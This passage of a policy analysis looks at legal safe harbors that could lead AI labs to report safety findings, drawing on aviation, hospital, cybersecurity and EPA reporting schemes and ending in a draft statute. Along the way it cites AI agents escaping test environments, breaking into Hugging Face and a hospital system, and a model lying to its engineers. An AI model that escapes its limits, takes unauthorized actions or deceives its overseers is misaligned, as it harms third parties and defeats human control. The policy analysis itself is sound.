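The evidence that legal protections encourage reporting is limited. Relief from penalties seems to lead companies to report more when they also expect inspections. There is less evidence that secrecy and privilege rules have this effect. Participation in the main federal program for sharing information about cyber threats fell by two-thirds in four years, while its legal protections stayed the same.

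### Five protections and what each leaves exposed

Before Congress passed its 2015 law on cyber threats, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* listed four reasons companies fear sharing information with the government: officials might release it under a public-records law, the company might lose intellectual property rights, a regulator might use the information against the company, and the disclosure might compromise people's privacy. A law can remove one of these fears without removing the others.

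If the lab whose model escaped its test environment writes a three-page report for a federal agency, five kinds of legal protection could apply.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials must refuse public-records requests for the report | The agency can act on the report, and plaintiffs can demand the lab's own copy |
| Non-waiver | Privileged material in the report stays privileged against everyone else | Logs and notes that were never privileged |
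| Inadmissibility | Nobody can use the report as evidence in court | Opponents may still read it and follow its leads, unless the law also bars discovery |
| Relief from penalties | The agency reduces or drops its own fines | Other agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act |
| Immunity from civil suits | Courts must dismiss certain lawsuits | Any lawsuit that the wording doesn't cover |

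Immunity is the easiest protection to misread, because it can apply to two different kinds of lawsuit. A customer might sue the lab for revealing the customer's data in the report, and the family of a patient who died after the model broke into a hospital's systems might sue over the death. Cybersecurity law gives immunity only from the first kind, and none of the five schemes protects a company from lawsuits by the people it has injured.

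The no-admission clauses in drug reports are weaker than inadmissibility, since they don't keep the report out of court.

### The report and the facts in it

A law can protect a report without protecting the facts in it. Congress did this in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, nobody can obtain a company's report through discovery or use it as evidence in court. The same protection covers drafts, messages and other records that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. The company's other records remain open to discovery.

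If a similar rule covered AI labs, it would protect the three-page report and the emails about its wording, but not the log of the escape, the engineer's original warning, or the messages in which managers allowed one week for a repair that needed four. It also would not protect an analysis that the lab used to fix the model as well, because reporting was not the analysis's only purpose.

If the protection covered the underlying documents as well as the report, a company could keep its most damaging documents from plaintiffs by filing them with an agency. Protecting only the report makes it safer to tell the government, because the report gives plaintiffs nothing new. But an engineer's internal memo is as risky to write as before, so lawyers who advise staff to phone instead of writing have no reason to change that advice.

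### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program in 1975. It soon had NASA collect the reports, reasoning that more people would report to an agency that couldn't punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else to tell NASA about actual or potential safety problems. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

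FAA regulations bar the agency from using reports filed under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days can also avoid a fine or a suspended license. According to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's summary, this waiver covers only inadvertent violations that involved no crime or accident, and the pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule.

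Judges have applied these conditions strictly. In a decision published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had not disputed that his violation was deliberate. The FAA had kept the program's promise not to use his report against him. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes another case, in which a pilot lost the waiver because the violation, though not deliberate, was not "inadvertent" either.

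NASA received about 400 reports a month when the program began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. A more recent issue of its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, gives figures of more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total.

The waiver probably doesn't explain the growth in reports, because its main conditions have hardly changed since 1979. There are more flights now, people can file online, and many airlines run their own reporting programs that pass reports to NASA. The waiver may still explain why pilots report at all, since many of them file a form after any mistake as insurance. There is no comparable country or period without the waiver to test this against.

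US airline travel has become far safer since 1976. NASA's alerts have helped with particular hazards, but collision-warning equipment, better engines and better training arrived in the same decades, so researchers can't tell how much the reports contributed.

The aviation program suits pilots particularly well because they mainly fear losing their licenses, and the agency that could revoke them has promised not to. An AI lab mainly fears lawsuits and action by state attorneys general, which a federal agency cannot prevent by promising to waive its own fines.

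### Hospitals and their error reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is meant to protect reports of medical errors and near misses from plaintiffs. A hospital collects these reports in a separate internal system and sends them to a patient safety organization, a government-certified group of outside experts. The organization compares reports from many hospitals and advises them. Courts normally can't admit this material as evidence or order anyone to produce it, and people who leak it face fines.

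The act does not protect patients' medical records, bills and other original records, or anything the hospital keeps separately from its protected system. An injured patient can therefore get the chart but not the hospital's analysis of what went wrong. Judges can release protected material in some criminal cases.

Hospitals and patients have disputed whether an incident report required by state law becomes privileged when the hospital puts it into its protected system.

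| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Kentucky, 2014 | Incident reports that the state requires are not privileged |
| *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, Kentucky, 2016 | A hospital can use the protected system if it also meets its state duties. If it doesn't, a judge can look for the missing information there |
| *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, Florida, 2017 | The act does not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors |
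| *In re BayCare Medical Group*, federal appeals court, 2024 | Material can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes |

These rulings took more than a decade to arrive, and courts still disagree. In 2010, a hospital lawyer could not have confidently told a surgeon whether a frank account would stay private. That uncertainty makes the protection less valuable to anyone deciding whether to write such an account.

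In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. But the Affordable Care Act required larger hospitals to work with one, or use an equivalent, if they wanted contracts with certain insurers. Some hospitals probably joined for that reason rather than for the legal privilege.

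The same inspector general reviewed records of hospitalized Medicare patients from October 2008, when the first patient safety organizations were just opening. Of the events that harmed patients, staff had reported only about one in seven to their hospital's own incident system. They had not thought of most of the unreported events as something to report. A privilege can't fix that problem, which also explains much of doctors' underreporting of drug side effects.

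About 27 percent of the Medicare patients in that review had suffered some harm from their care, compared with 25 percent in a similar review of patients from October 2018. The act may have prevented a worse result, but there is no sign of the large improvement its supporters wanted.

### Sharing cyber threats

Congress gave companies broader protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website, and "defensive measures" against attacks. It exempts this information from public-records laws, preserves any legal privilege, and prevents regulators from using the information to penalize a company's lawful activities. It also gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing the information with one another.

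The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) adds immunity from suits for sharing or receiving the information. Companies must follow the law's procedures, which generally means sending the information to the government through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. They must also remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The law creates no duty to share information or act on a warning.

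These protections are generous, but the information they cover rarely incriminates anyone. A list of hostile addresses doesn't show that a company was careless. An account of how attackers used those addresses to get in might show that, but much of it would not count as an indicator.

The Department of Homeland Security's main channel for sharing cyber threat information is a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. The department's inspector general gives figures on the service in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

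| Year | Participants outside the federal government | All participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants on weak outreach. Much of the drop in volume came from one federal agency that stopped contributing in 2022, as FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also reported. The rebound in 2024 came mostly from one private company, which supplied 89 percent of the information in the collection open to all participants. Volume is therefore a poor measure of how many companies are willing to share. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress on the quality of the information while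 the number of participants was still rising.

The same protections applied when participation was growing and when it collapsed, so they evidently weren't enough to keep companies involved. Sharing may not have fallen overall, however, because companies can also exchange threat information with each other or through industry groups and keep the law's protection.

The law's expiration gave researchers a rough test of whether companies need the protection. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 until the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A further extension, signed on February 3, 2026, applied retroactively and ran to September 30 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026)). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta,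 2026) reported that Congress then moved the expiration date to December 11.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the law, companies might become less willing to share information and the market for some security services might collapse. But when the law lapsed in 2025, the lapse had almost no effect on members of one health-care sharing group, its security chief said, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers.

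The lapse was short, companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law, and both men speak for companies that were already sharing. Their evidence suggests that companies don't stop sharing as soon as protection disappears, but it can't show whether they would have started without that protection.

As of December 5, 2026, the law is six days from expiring again. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups want a 10-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version includes one, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants the law to come with limits on federal contacts with social media companies. A company deciding whether to build a sharing program can't be sure the law will still protect it when the program is ready.

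### A reporting duty with protections attached

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 combines legal protections with a duty to report. Companies it covers will have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

Required reports of cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are exempt from public-records laws, don't waive privilege and generally can't be used in court. Federal, state and local governments can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a report, unless a regulator lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with the agency. The government can still use a report to prosecute crimes arising from the attack. Companies that report voluntarily get most of the same protections, including the ban on using the report in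 court.

The law also gives companies immunity from suits "solely based" on submitting a required report. Customers whose data the attackers stole can still sue over a company's poor security.

Nobody knows yet whether these protections encourage reporting. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for a final one. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. When it does, reports will almost certainly increase, but the obvious cause will be the duty to report. To learn what the protections add, researchers would have to look at how candid the reports are, or whether companies the rule doesn't cover also start reporting.

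### Polluters who turn themselves in

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the best-studied scheme, and it relies almost entirely on relief from penalties. Under its audit policy, which dates from 1995, a company that finds its own violation of environmental law can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense. It must meet nine conditions:

- It found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program.
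- The law did not already require the monitoring that revealed it.
- It told the EPA within 21 days.
- It did so before an inspector, plaintiff or other outsider was likely to find the violation.
- It fixed the problem, normally within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation there in the past three years.
- The violation caused no serious harm and posed no imminent danger.
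- It cooperated with the agency.

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that meets every condition except the first, which is finding the violation through an audit or compliance management system, still gets a 75 percent reduction in the punitive part of its penalty. The EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, but it can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy doesn't make the disclosure secret, keep it out of court or stop neighbors from suing.

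In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the policy if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. The finding about immunity is among the most direct evidence for premise 5. The finding about enforcement matters as much, because a company that doesn't expect to be fined gains little from relief from fines.

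In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found by its usual methods. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more likely to concern missing paperwork than illegal emissions. Companies may have been withholding serious violations, or they may have had fewer of them. In 2012 the EPA considered scaling the program back, partly because few disclosures fell in its priority areas.

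In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied whether companies that reported their own violations behaved better afterward. Facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Inspectors also gave these facilities less attention, a benefit that the written policy doesn't promise. Toffel and Short concluded that this lighter treatment was justified.

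Of the five schemes, this one has the strongest evidence of better conduct after reporting, but that evidence doesn't prove that the policy caused the improvement. A company that hires a new environmental manager may start to audit itself, report what it finds and cut its emissions, all because of the new manager. Even if that explains the improvement, voluntary reports helped regulators tell the careful companies from the others.

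### The earlier calculation with protection

In the invented calculation about a hidden safety finding, silence was cheaper unless the finding had at least a 75 percent chance of surfacing. If protection lowers Ld, the loss if harm follows disclosure, from $300 million to $200 million, and lowers C, the cost of regulatory attention, from $5 million to $2 million, disclosure costs 5 percent of $200 million plus $2 million, or $12 million. The break-even chance of exposure then falls to 35 percent. Relief from penalties would lower C the most and would also remove some fines from Ld. Confidentiality lowers C by sparing the lab bad publicity. Non-waiver and inadmissibility lower Ld because plaintiffs have less to quote in a later lawsuit. Immunity from suits over the report itself barely changes Ld. Immunity from suits over the injury could cut Ld to almost nothing, and the lab would then report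 even a finding that was certain to stay hidden. None of the five protections changes s, the chance of exposure. With the break-even at 35 percent, a lab that puts s at 20 percent would still stay silent, so protection works best alongside something that raises s, such as inspections or whistleblowers.

### The case against protecting reports

The main objection is that legal protection can hide negligence. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It reported this through a program that spares airlines from fines if they disclose violations and stop them at once. An FAA supervisor accepted the report, and the airline flew the planes 1,451 more times before finishing the inspections. The public found out because two FAA inspectors blew the whistle. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for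 $7.5 million.

Southwest broke the program's conditions and the supervising official failed to enforce them, but the official had little reason to be strict with an airline that was cooperating. A program that depends on good relations with companies will always face this pressure. Publishing reports after a delay would let outsiders check them, but it would also remove some of the confidentiality that made companies willing to report.

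Legal protection for reports can also deprive victims of proof. With this in mind, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right in 2004 to see records of medical errors. Defenders of protection usually reply that victims lose nothing, because the original records remain available and the protected analysis might never have been written without the protection. Evidence from cybersecurity supports the point about unwritten analysis, since many lawyers there now prefer that nobody write a report. The reply is weaker where the law requires a report, because the company has to write one anyway and protection can at most make it franker.

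The first half of the reply depends on how easily a victim can interpret the original records. A doctor can usually explain a hospital chart to a jury. The log of an AI agent's work may run to thousands of pages, and a family that receives it without the lab's analysis would have to pay experts to redo that analysis. Privilege over the analysis could therefore cost the family more than it costs an injured patient.

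Critics also say that legal protection encourages trivial reports. The minor violations in the EPA's files fit this complaint, as does the fact that one company submitted most of the cyber indicators. Pilots who file a form after every slip are partly protecting their licenses. But trivial reports are little burden to an agency with enough staff to sort through them, and United's near miss in 1974 would have looked trivial to most people until the TWA crash. The stronger complaint is that companies report minor problems while leaving out larger ones, which counting reports cannot reveal.

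A further worry is that forgiving offenses will encourage them. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how to avoid this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the chance that regulators discover it is 20 percent. A company that keeps quiet pays $2 million on average. If the fine for companies that confess is just under $2 million, they have a reason to confess, and breaking the rule still costs them about as much as before. Regulators also save the expense of finding the violation.

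A full waiver goes further and does weaken deterrence, unless the company has to pay in some other way, such as by repairing the damage. The effect depends on the chance of discovery. If regulators would find only one in a hundred contained failures at AI labs, the expected fine for silence is $100,000, so regulators would give up very little by waiving it and the lab would gain very little from the waiver.

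## What a safe harbor for AI safety findings would need

A promise to waive fines does little for an AI lab that doesn't expect to be fined. A safe harbor would also have to address lawsuits, bad publicity and the reactions of officials to change such a lab's decision about disclosing its findings. The protections labs have as of December 2026 mostly address publicity.

### What protects a lab's report now

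California exempts incident reports and summaries of labs' internal risk assessments from its public records law. But the Office of Emergency Services can forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't keep reports out of court or stop the attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, from relying on them. New York's law, which closely follows California's, doesn't keep reports out of court either.

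The EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they collect. The AI Office can still use a company's report to open an investigation or impose a fine. European plaintiffs have usually had less power than Americans to demand a company's files, but by December 9, 2026, member states must apply a revised product liability directive that covers software and lets judges order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence.

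Texas already has a safe harbor for companies that test their own systems. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to incite self-harm. A company has a defense if it discovered its own violation through red-teaming or other testing. This encourages testing, but the law doesn't require companies to tell anyone what they find.

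Federal officials have started to apply the 2015 law on cyber threats to AI companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it found. Most were messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model early. The government cited the 2015 law, among other grounds, because it had drawn up the partner lists from labs' confidential customer lists. No court has ruled on that argument.

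The law would cover only some safety findings. A log showing how a model exploited a software flaw might count as a cyber threat indicator, but a log showing that a model lied to its engineers probably would not. If Congress lets the law lapse on December 11, information that companies shared before then will remain protected, but later reports will not.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in mid-November the White House's Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that older standards for taking action had a "chilling effect" on information sharing. The account comes from a software vendor's news page and rests on one unnamed official. Even if the account is accurate, the advice can't bind state attorneys general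 or private plaintiffs, who have brought most of the lawsuits that labs fear.

### Sharing with government testers and rival labs

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Companies that joined the institute's research consortium signed cooperative research agreements. Federal law bars agencies from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that they obtain under such agreements.

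The government has withheld the newer framework for pre-release reviews in full, according to Bot Mutiny, which describes it as a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know whether labs must tell reviewers about problems the labs have found themselves, or what officials may do with the information. The administration has also been vague about Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, some of which AI models will discover. When it launched in July, officials had not specified how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

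The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, isn't legally binding. The institute isn't a regulator and can't fine labs. It is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act applies to it, but the act has exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as unauthorized access, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the agreement, one lab could warn another about a dangerous fault without any government official learning of it, and the agreement can't protect either lab's files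 from discovery in a lawsuit.

| Recipient of the finding | Can the public obtain it? | Can US plaintiffs demand the lab's copy? | Can the recipient punish the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes | No, but it can forward the report to agencies that can |
| EU AI Office | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| US testing center | Generally not | Yes | It has no power to fine |
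| UK AI Security Institute | Generally not | Yes | No |
| Other members of the Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes | No |

### Who the existing proposals would protect

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would cover AI products that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in serving clients. If an AI error harmed a client, the developer would be immune from most civil suits if it had published a model card and a model specification. The model card describes how the model performs, and the specification describes how the developer wants it to behave. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

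The bill rests on the idea that a professional who understands a tool's limits can catch its mistakes. It would give labs a strong reason to publish failures they might otherwise hide. But immunity would leave an injured client able to sue only the professional, who may have had no way to spot the error. It also wouldn't protect a lab whose model escaped during a test, since no professional was using it. The bill hasn't become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

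*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbor for auditors who examine AI labs. Auditors are small compared with the companies they examine, and a lab could sue one over a critical report that hurt its share price. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would qualify for protection only if they followed established good practice, disclosed findings responsibly and didn't misuse sensitive data. The safe harbor would cover lawsuits and account suspensions, but it should not create a "liability gap" in which neither the lab nor the auditor has to pay for harm.

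Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about shielding labs from liability. They think the argument for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even good safeguards could not have prevented. They also warn that granting broad immunity in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

Independent researchers who test models without the lab's invitation need a similar safe harbor, because they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats for breaking the terms of service. Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many of these researchers don't report the flaws they find, and offer legal wording that labs can adopt to protect them. Of 12 reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared in *FLARE-AI*, only three let people report anonymously. None of the ten state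 bills that Disclose.io reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) includes a safe harbor for security research that uses AI.

A lab can protect outside researchers by promising not to sue them or close their accounts, but it can't protect itself that way because it doesn't control the people who might sue or fine it. Protection for the lab has to come from a legislature, and neither the RISE Act nor *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes it for a lab that reports its own finding to a government.

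### Choosing the terms

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing incidents and other security information second in importance among their priorities. The ranking doesn't show what would make labs trust such a system with their safety findings.

**Which findings qualify.** A rule limited to actual harm would exclude the useful warnings, which come before anyone is hurt. A broad rule would let a lab report every odd result as insurance against penalties, as some pilots do, or avoid a fine for a serious product defect by reporting it as a research curiosity. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident is a reasonable starting point, because it covers near misses but requires a significant action that nobody instructed. It leaves out dangerous abilities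 discovered in tests, which need their own category. A rule could use the thresholds in a lab's published safety framework, although a lab that set its thresholds high would then have little to report.

A short reporting deadline gets a warning out while it is still useful, but produces thin reports from engineers who don't yet know what happened. A longer deadline gives engineers time for analysis, but also gives lawyers time to soften the report. Asking for a brief notice first and a full account later reduces this conflict. When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorized messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not grasp the messages' importance. Under a 10-day deadline that began when the first team recognized the problem, a notice would have been due in early June, about a month before the agents broke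 into Hugging Face. A deadline that began only when executives understood the problem would reward a company for poor internal communication.

Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks protects only the report itself from discovery. The same rule for AI would leave engineers' memos open to use in lawsuits, which would make them risky to write, but protecting the memos too could deprive an injured family of its best evidence. The case for protecting only the report is stronger for AI labs than for companies reporting cyberattacks, because a lab's engineers have to analyze their models' failures anyway to improve them. A rule could also require the lab to give families a plain timeline of what the model did, which would help them understand the logs without exposing the lab's internal opinions.

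Few people would object to ending protection for a lab that knowingly left out the worst facts. Repeat failures are harder to judge. The EPA's three-year bar on repeat violations makes sense for a leaking tank, but an AI lab that tests heavily will see the same kind of misbehavior many times. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and a strict repeat clause would have withdrawn protection after the first. Such a clause would also penalize the labs that test most thoroughly. Failure to act after a report is a better reason to end protection, as in the case of Southwest's uninspected planes. But some faults have no known repair, so a lab should be able to satisfy the duty to act by keeping the model away from uses in which the fault could do serious harm.

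A safe harbor would need to specify whether the recipient of findings may also punish labs. A recipient that can't punish will probably hear more, which is why the aviation program sends pilots' reports to NASA. But such a recipient can't force a lab to fix anything, whereas the FDA can take a dangerous drug off the market.

The US testing center formally resembles NASA, but its independence is in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

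In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the US AI testing center would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the center. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money.

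A lab may fear retaliation from the White House more than a fine. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that, under the secret framework, the executive branch chooses which companies can release models and which customers get them. Allen also accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limit the use of their technology, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, the plaintiff in the records lawsuit, so this is one side's account. Even so, Anthropic's lawyers could be wary of the federal process for incident reports, because a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, is designing it.

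The task force has sometimes used threatening language. In October it told labs, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Secrecy makes it hard to test the fear that labs will be punished for reporting bad news. If a lab reported bad news and then waited longer for approval of its next model, outsiders would have no records to show it.

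### A draft rule

The invented rule below shows one way to make these choices. It is written as a federal statute because only Congress could bind both federal and state officials and courts.

1. A company that develops frontier models may send the federal testing center a protected report about a model that acts outside its operators' limits, a test result above a danger threshold in the company's published safety framework, or a failed safeguard that could have led to serious harm. Nobody needs to have been hurt.
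2. The company must send a short notice within 10 days after an employee responsible for safety or security recognizes the problem, and a full account within 45 days. It must send the notice before it learns that an outsider knows about the problem, unless dated records show that it was already preparing one.
3. The center must keep the report confidential. It may warn other labs and possible victims without naming the company, and must publish anonymous summaries twice a year.
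4. In civil cases, nobody may obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence, and sending it waives no privilege. This also covers documents that the company wrote only to prepare the report. All other records stay open to discovery. The company must preserve its logs for 10 years, let the center examine them, and give anyone who sues over an injury from the same fault a timeline of what the model did.
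5. The center can't penalize the company. No other federal or state agency may fine it over the reported problem, or deny it a contract because it reported. Agencies may still restrict a dangerous model.
6. The full account must include a date, no more than 90 days away, by which the company will repair the fault or bar the model from uses in which the fault could cause serious harm.
7. The company loses the protection of clauses 4 and 5 if it knowingly omits or misstates an important fact, or misses its own repair date. A later repeat doesn't end protection if the company made the repair on time.
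8. The rule doesn't stop criminal prosecutions or lawsuits by injured people, and it doesn't replace any legal duty to report.

### Three cases

In the first case, a lab discovers before release that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The result crosses a threshold in the lab's framework. The lab notifies the center six days later, and its report qualifies for the safe harbor. Government scientists can check the result and warn other labs, and the company can add safeguards or shelve the model. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, victims can still sue and obtain the original test results, but not the report. Under California's current rules, the state might wait up to three months for a summary.

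The rule wouldn't remove every drawback of reporting. The lab has probably broken no law by building the model, so relief from fines is worth little to it. It may worry more that officials will ask it to stop the research, as the National Security Agency reportedly did over cryptography. Clause 5 also lets officials restrict the model, and a safe harbor that took away this power would defeat the purpose of telling a government.

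In the second case, engineers find in June that the lab's agents have been posting on a stranger's website. The lab tells nobody. A journalist calls on September 1, and the lab files a notice the next day. The lab gets no protection, because it missed the 10-day deadline and an outsider already knew. If it had found the posts on August 29 and begun drafting a notice on August 30, it would qualify despite the journalist's call.

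Refusing protection here is sensible, since the lab had almost nothing to gain from staying silent after the journalist called. But refusal leaves a lab that has missed the deadline with no legal reason to report, and the lab has more to explain as time passes. The EPA reduces some penalties for imperfect disclosures instead of waiving them. A similar reduction for late reports would give the lab some reason to come forward in July, but it would also make the first deadline easier to ignore.

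In the third case, the lab reports the escape described earlier and promises a four-week repair. Managers allow one week for the repair and then release the model. Eight months later an agent breaks into a hospital's scheduling system, and a patient who misses an operation dies. The lab missed its repair date, so it loses its protection. Agencies can fine it, and the family can use the report to prove that the lab knew about the problem. Even if the lab had kept its protection, the family could have sued using the engineer's memo and the logs.

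Because clause 7 can turn a protected report into evidence, lawyers may advise a lab to promise only easy repairs, or not to report a fault that it can't afford to fix. Keeping the report out of court even after a broken promise would remove the reason for that advice, and the family would lose little if the memo existed. But if the engineer had raised the problem only by phone, the report might be the only written proof, which is a good reason to keep the clause even if some faults go unreported. If the lab had made the repair on time but the repair had failed, the report would stay out of court and the family would have to rely on the lab's other records.

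### Protection, a duty to report, or both

The main alternative to a safe harbor is to require reports and penalize labs that fail to make them. A legal duty covers labs that would never volunteer anything, and a lawyer can't advise a client to ignore it. But it works only for the events it names, and only if officials can find out when a lab breaks it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current regimes don't reliably lead to reports or independent investigations. California officials, for example, said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation.

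The US government appears to have tried both approaches. In October, after Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its own incidents, the Super Intelligence Force described reporting as a national security obligation, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). If the November account is right, the task force turned to relief from liability about five weeks later. Neither approach has been in place long enough to show whether it produces more reports.

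The earlier invented calculation shows how legal protection and a fine for silence can work together. With a 20 percent chance that a hidden finding would surface in a lawsuit, silence cost the lab $9 million on average. Disclosure cost $20 million without legal protection and $12 million with it. A fine for silence therefore has to add $11 million to the lab's expected costs if reports are unprotected, but only $3 million if they are protected. How large the fine must be depends on how often regulators discover silence.

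| Chance that regulators discover the silence | Fine needed without protection | Fine needed with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $55 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $22 million | $6 million |
| 100% | $11 million | $3 million |

California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small in every row. The EU's maximum, which is never below €15 million, could be enough in several rows, but it applies only to what EU law requires labs to report. Protection also means that regulators give up fines they might have collected and plaintiffs lose a document they might have used.

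Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on NASA's program for pilots. Labs would have to report serious harm and could report near misses safely. A lab unsure which category an event belonged to might still fear that a voluntary report would prove it had broken the disclosure requirement. Legislators could remove that fear by counting a voluntary report as meeting the requirement if it arrived within the mandatory deadline.

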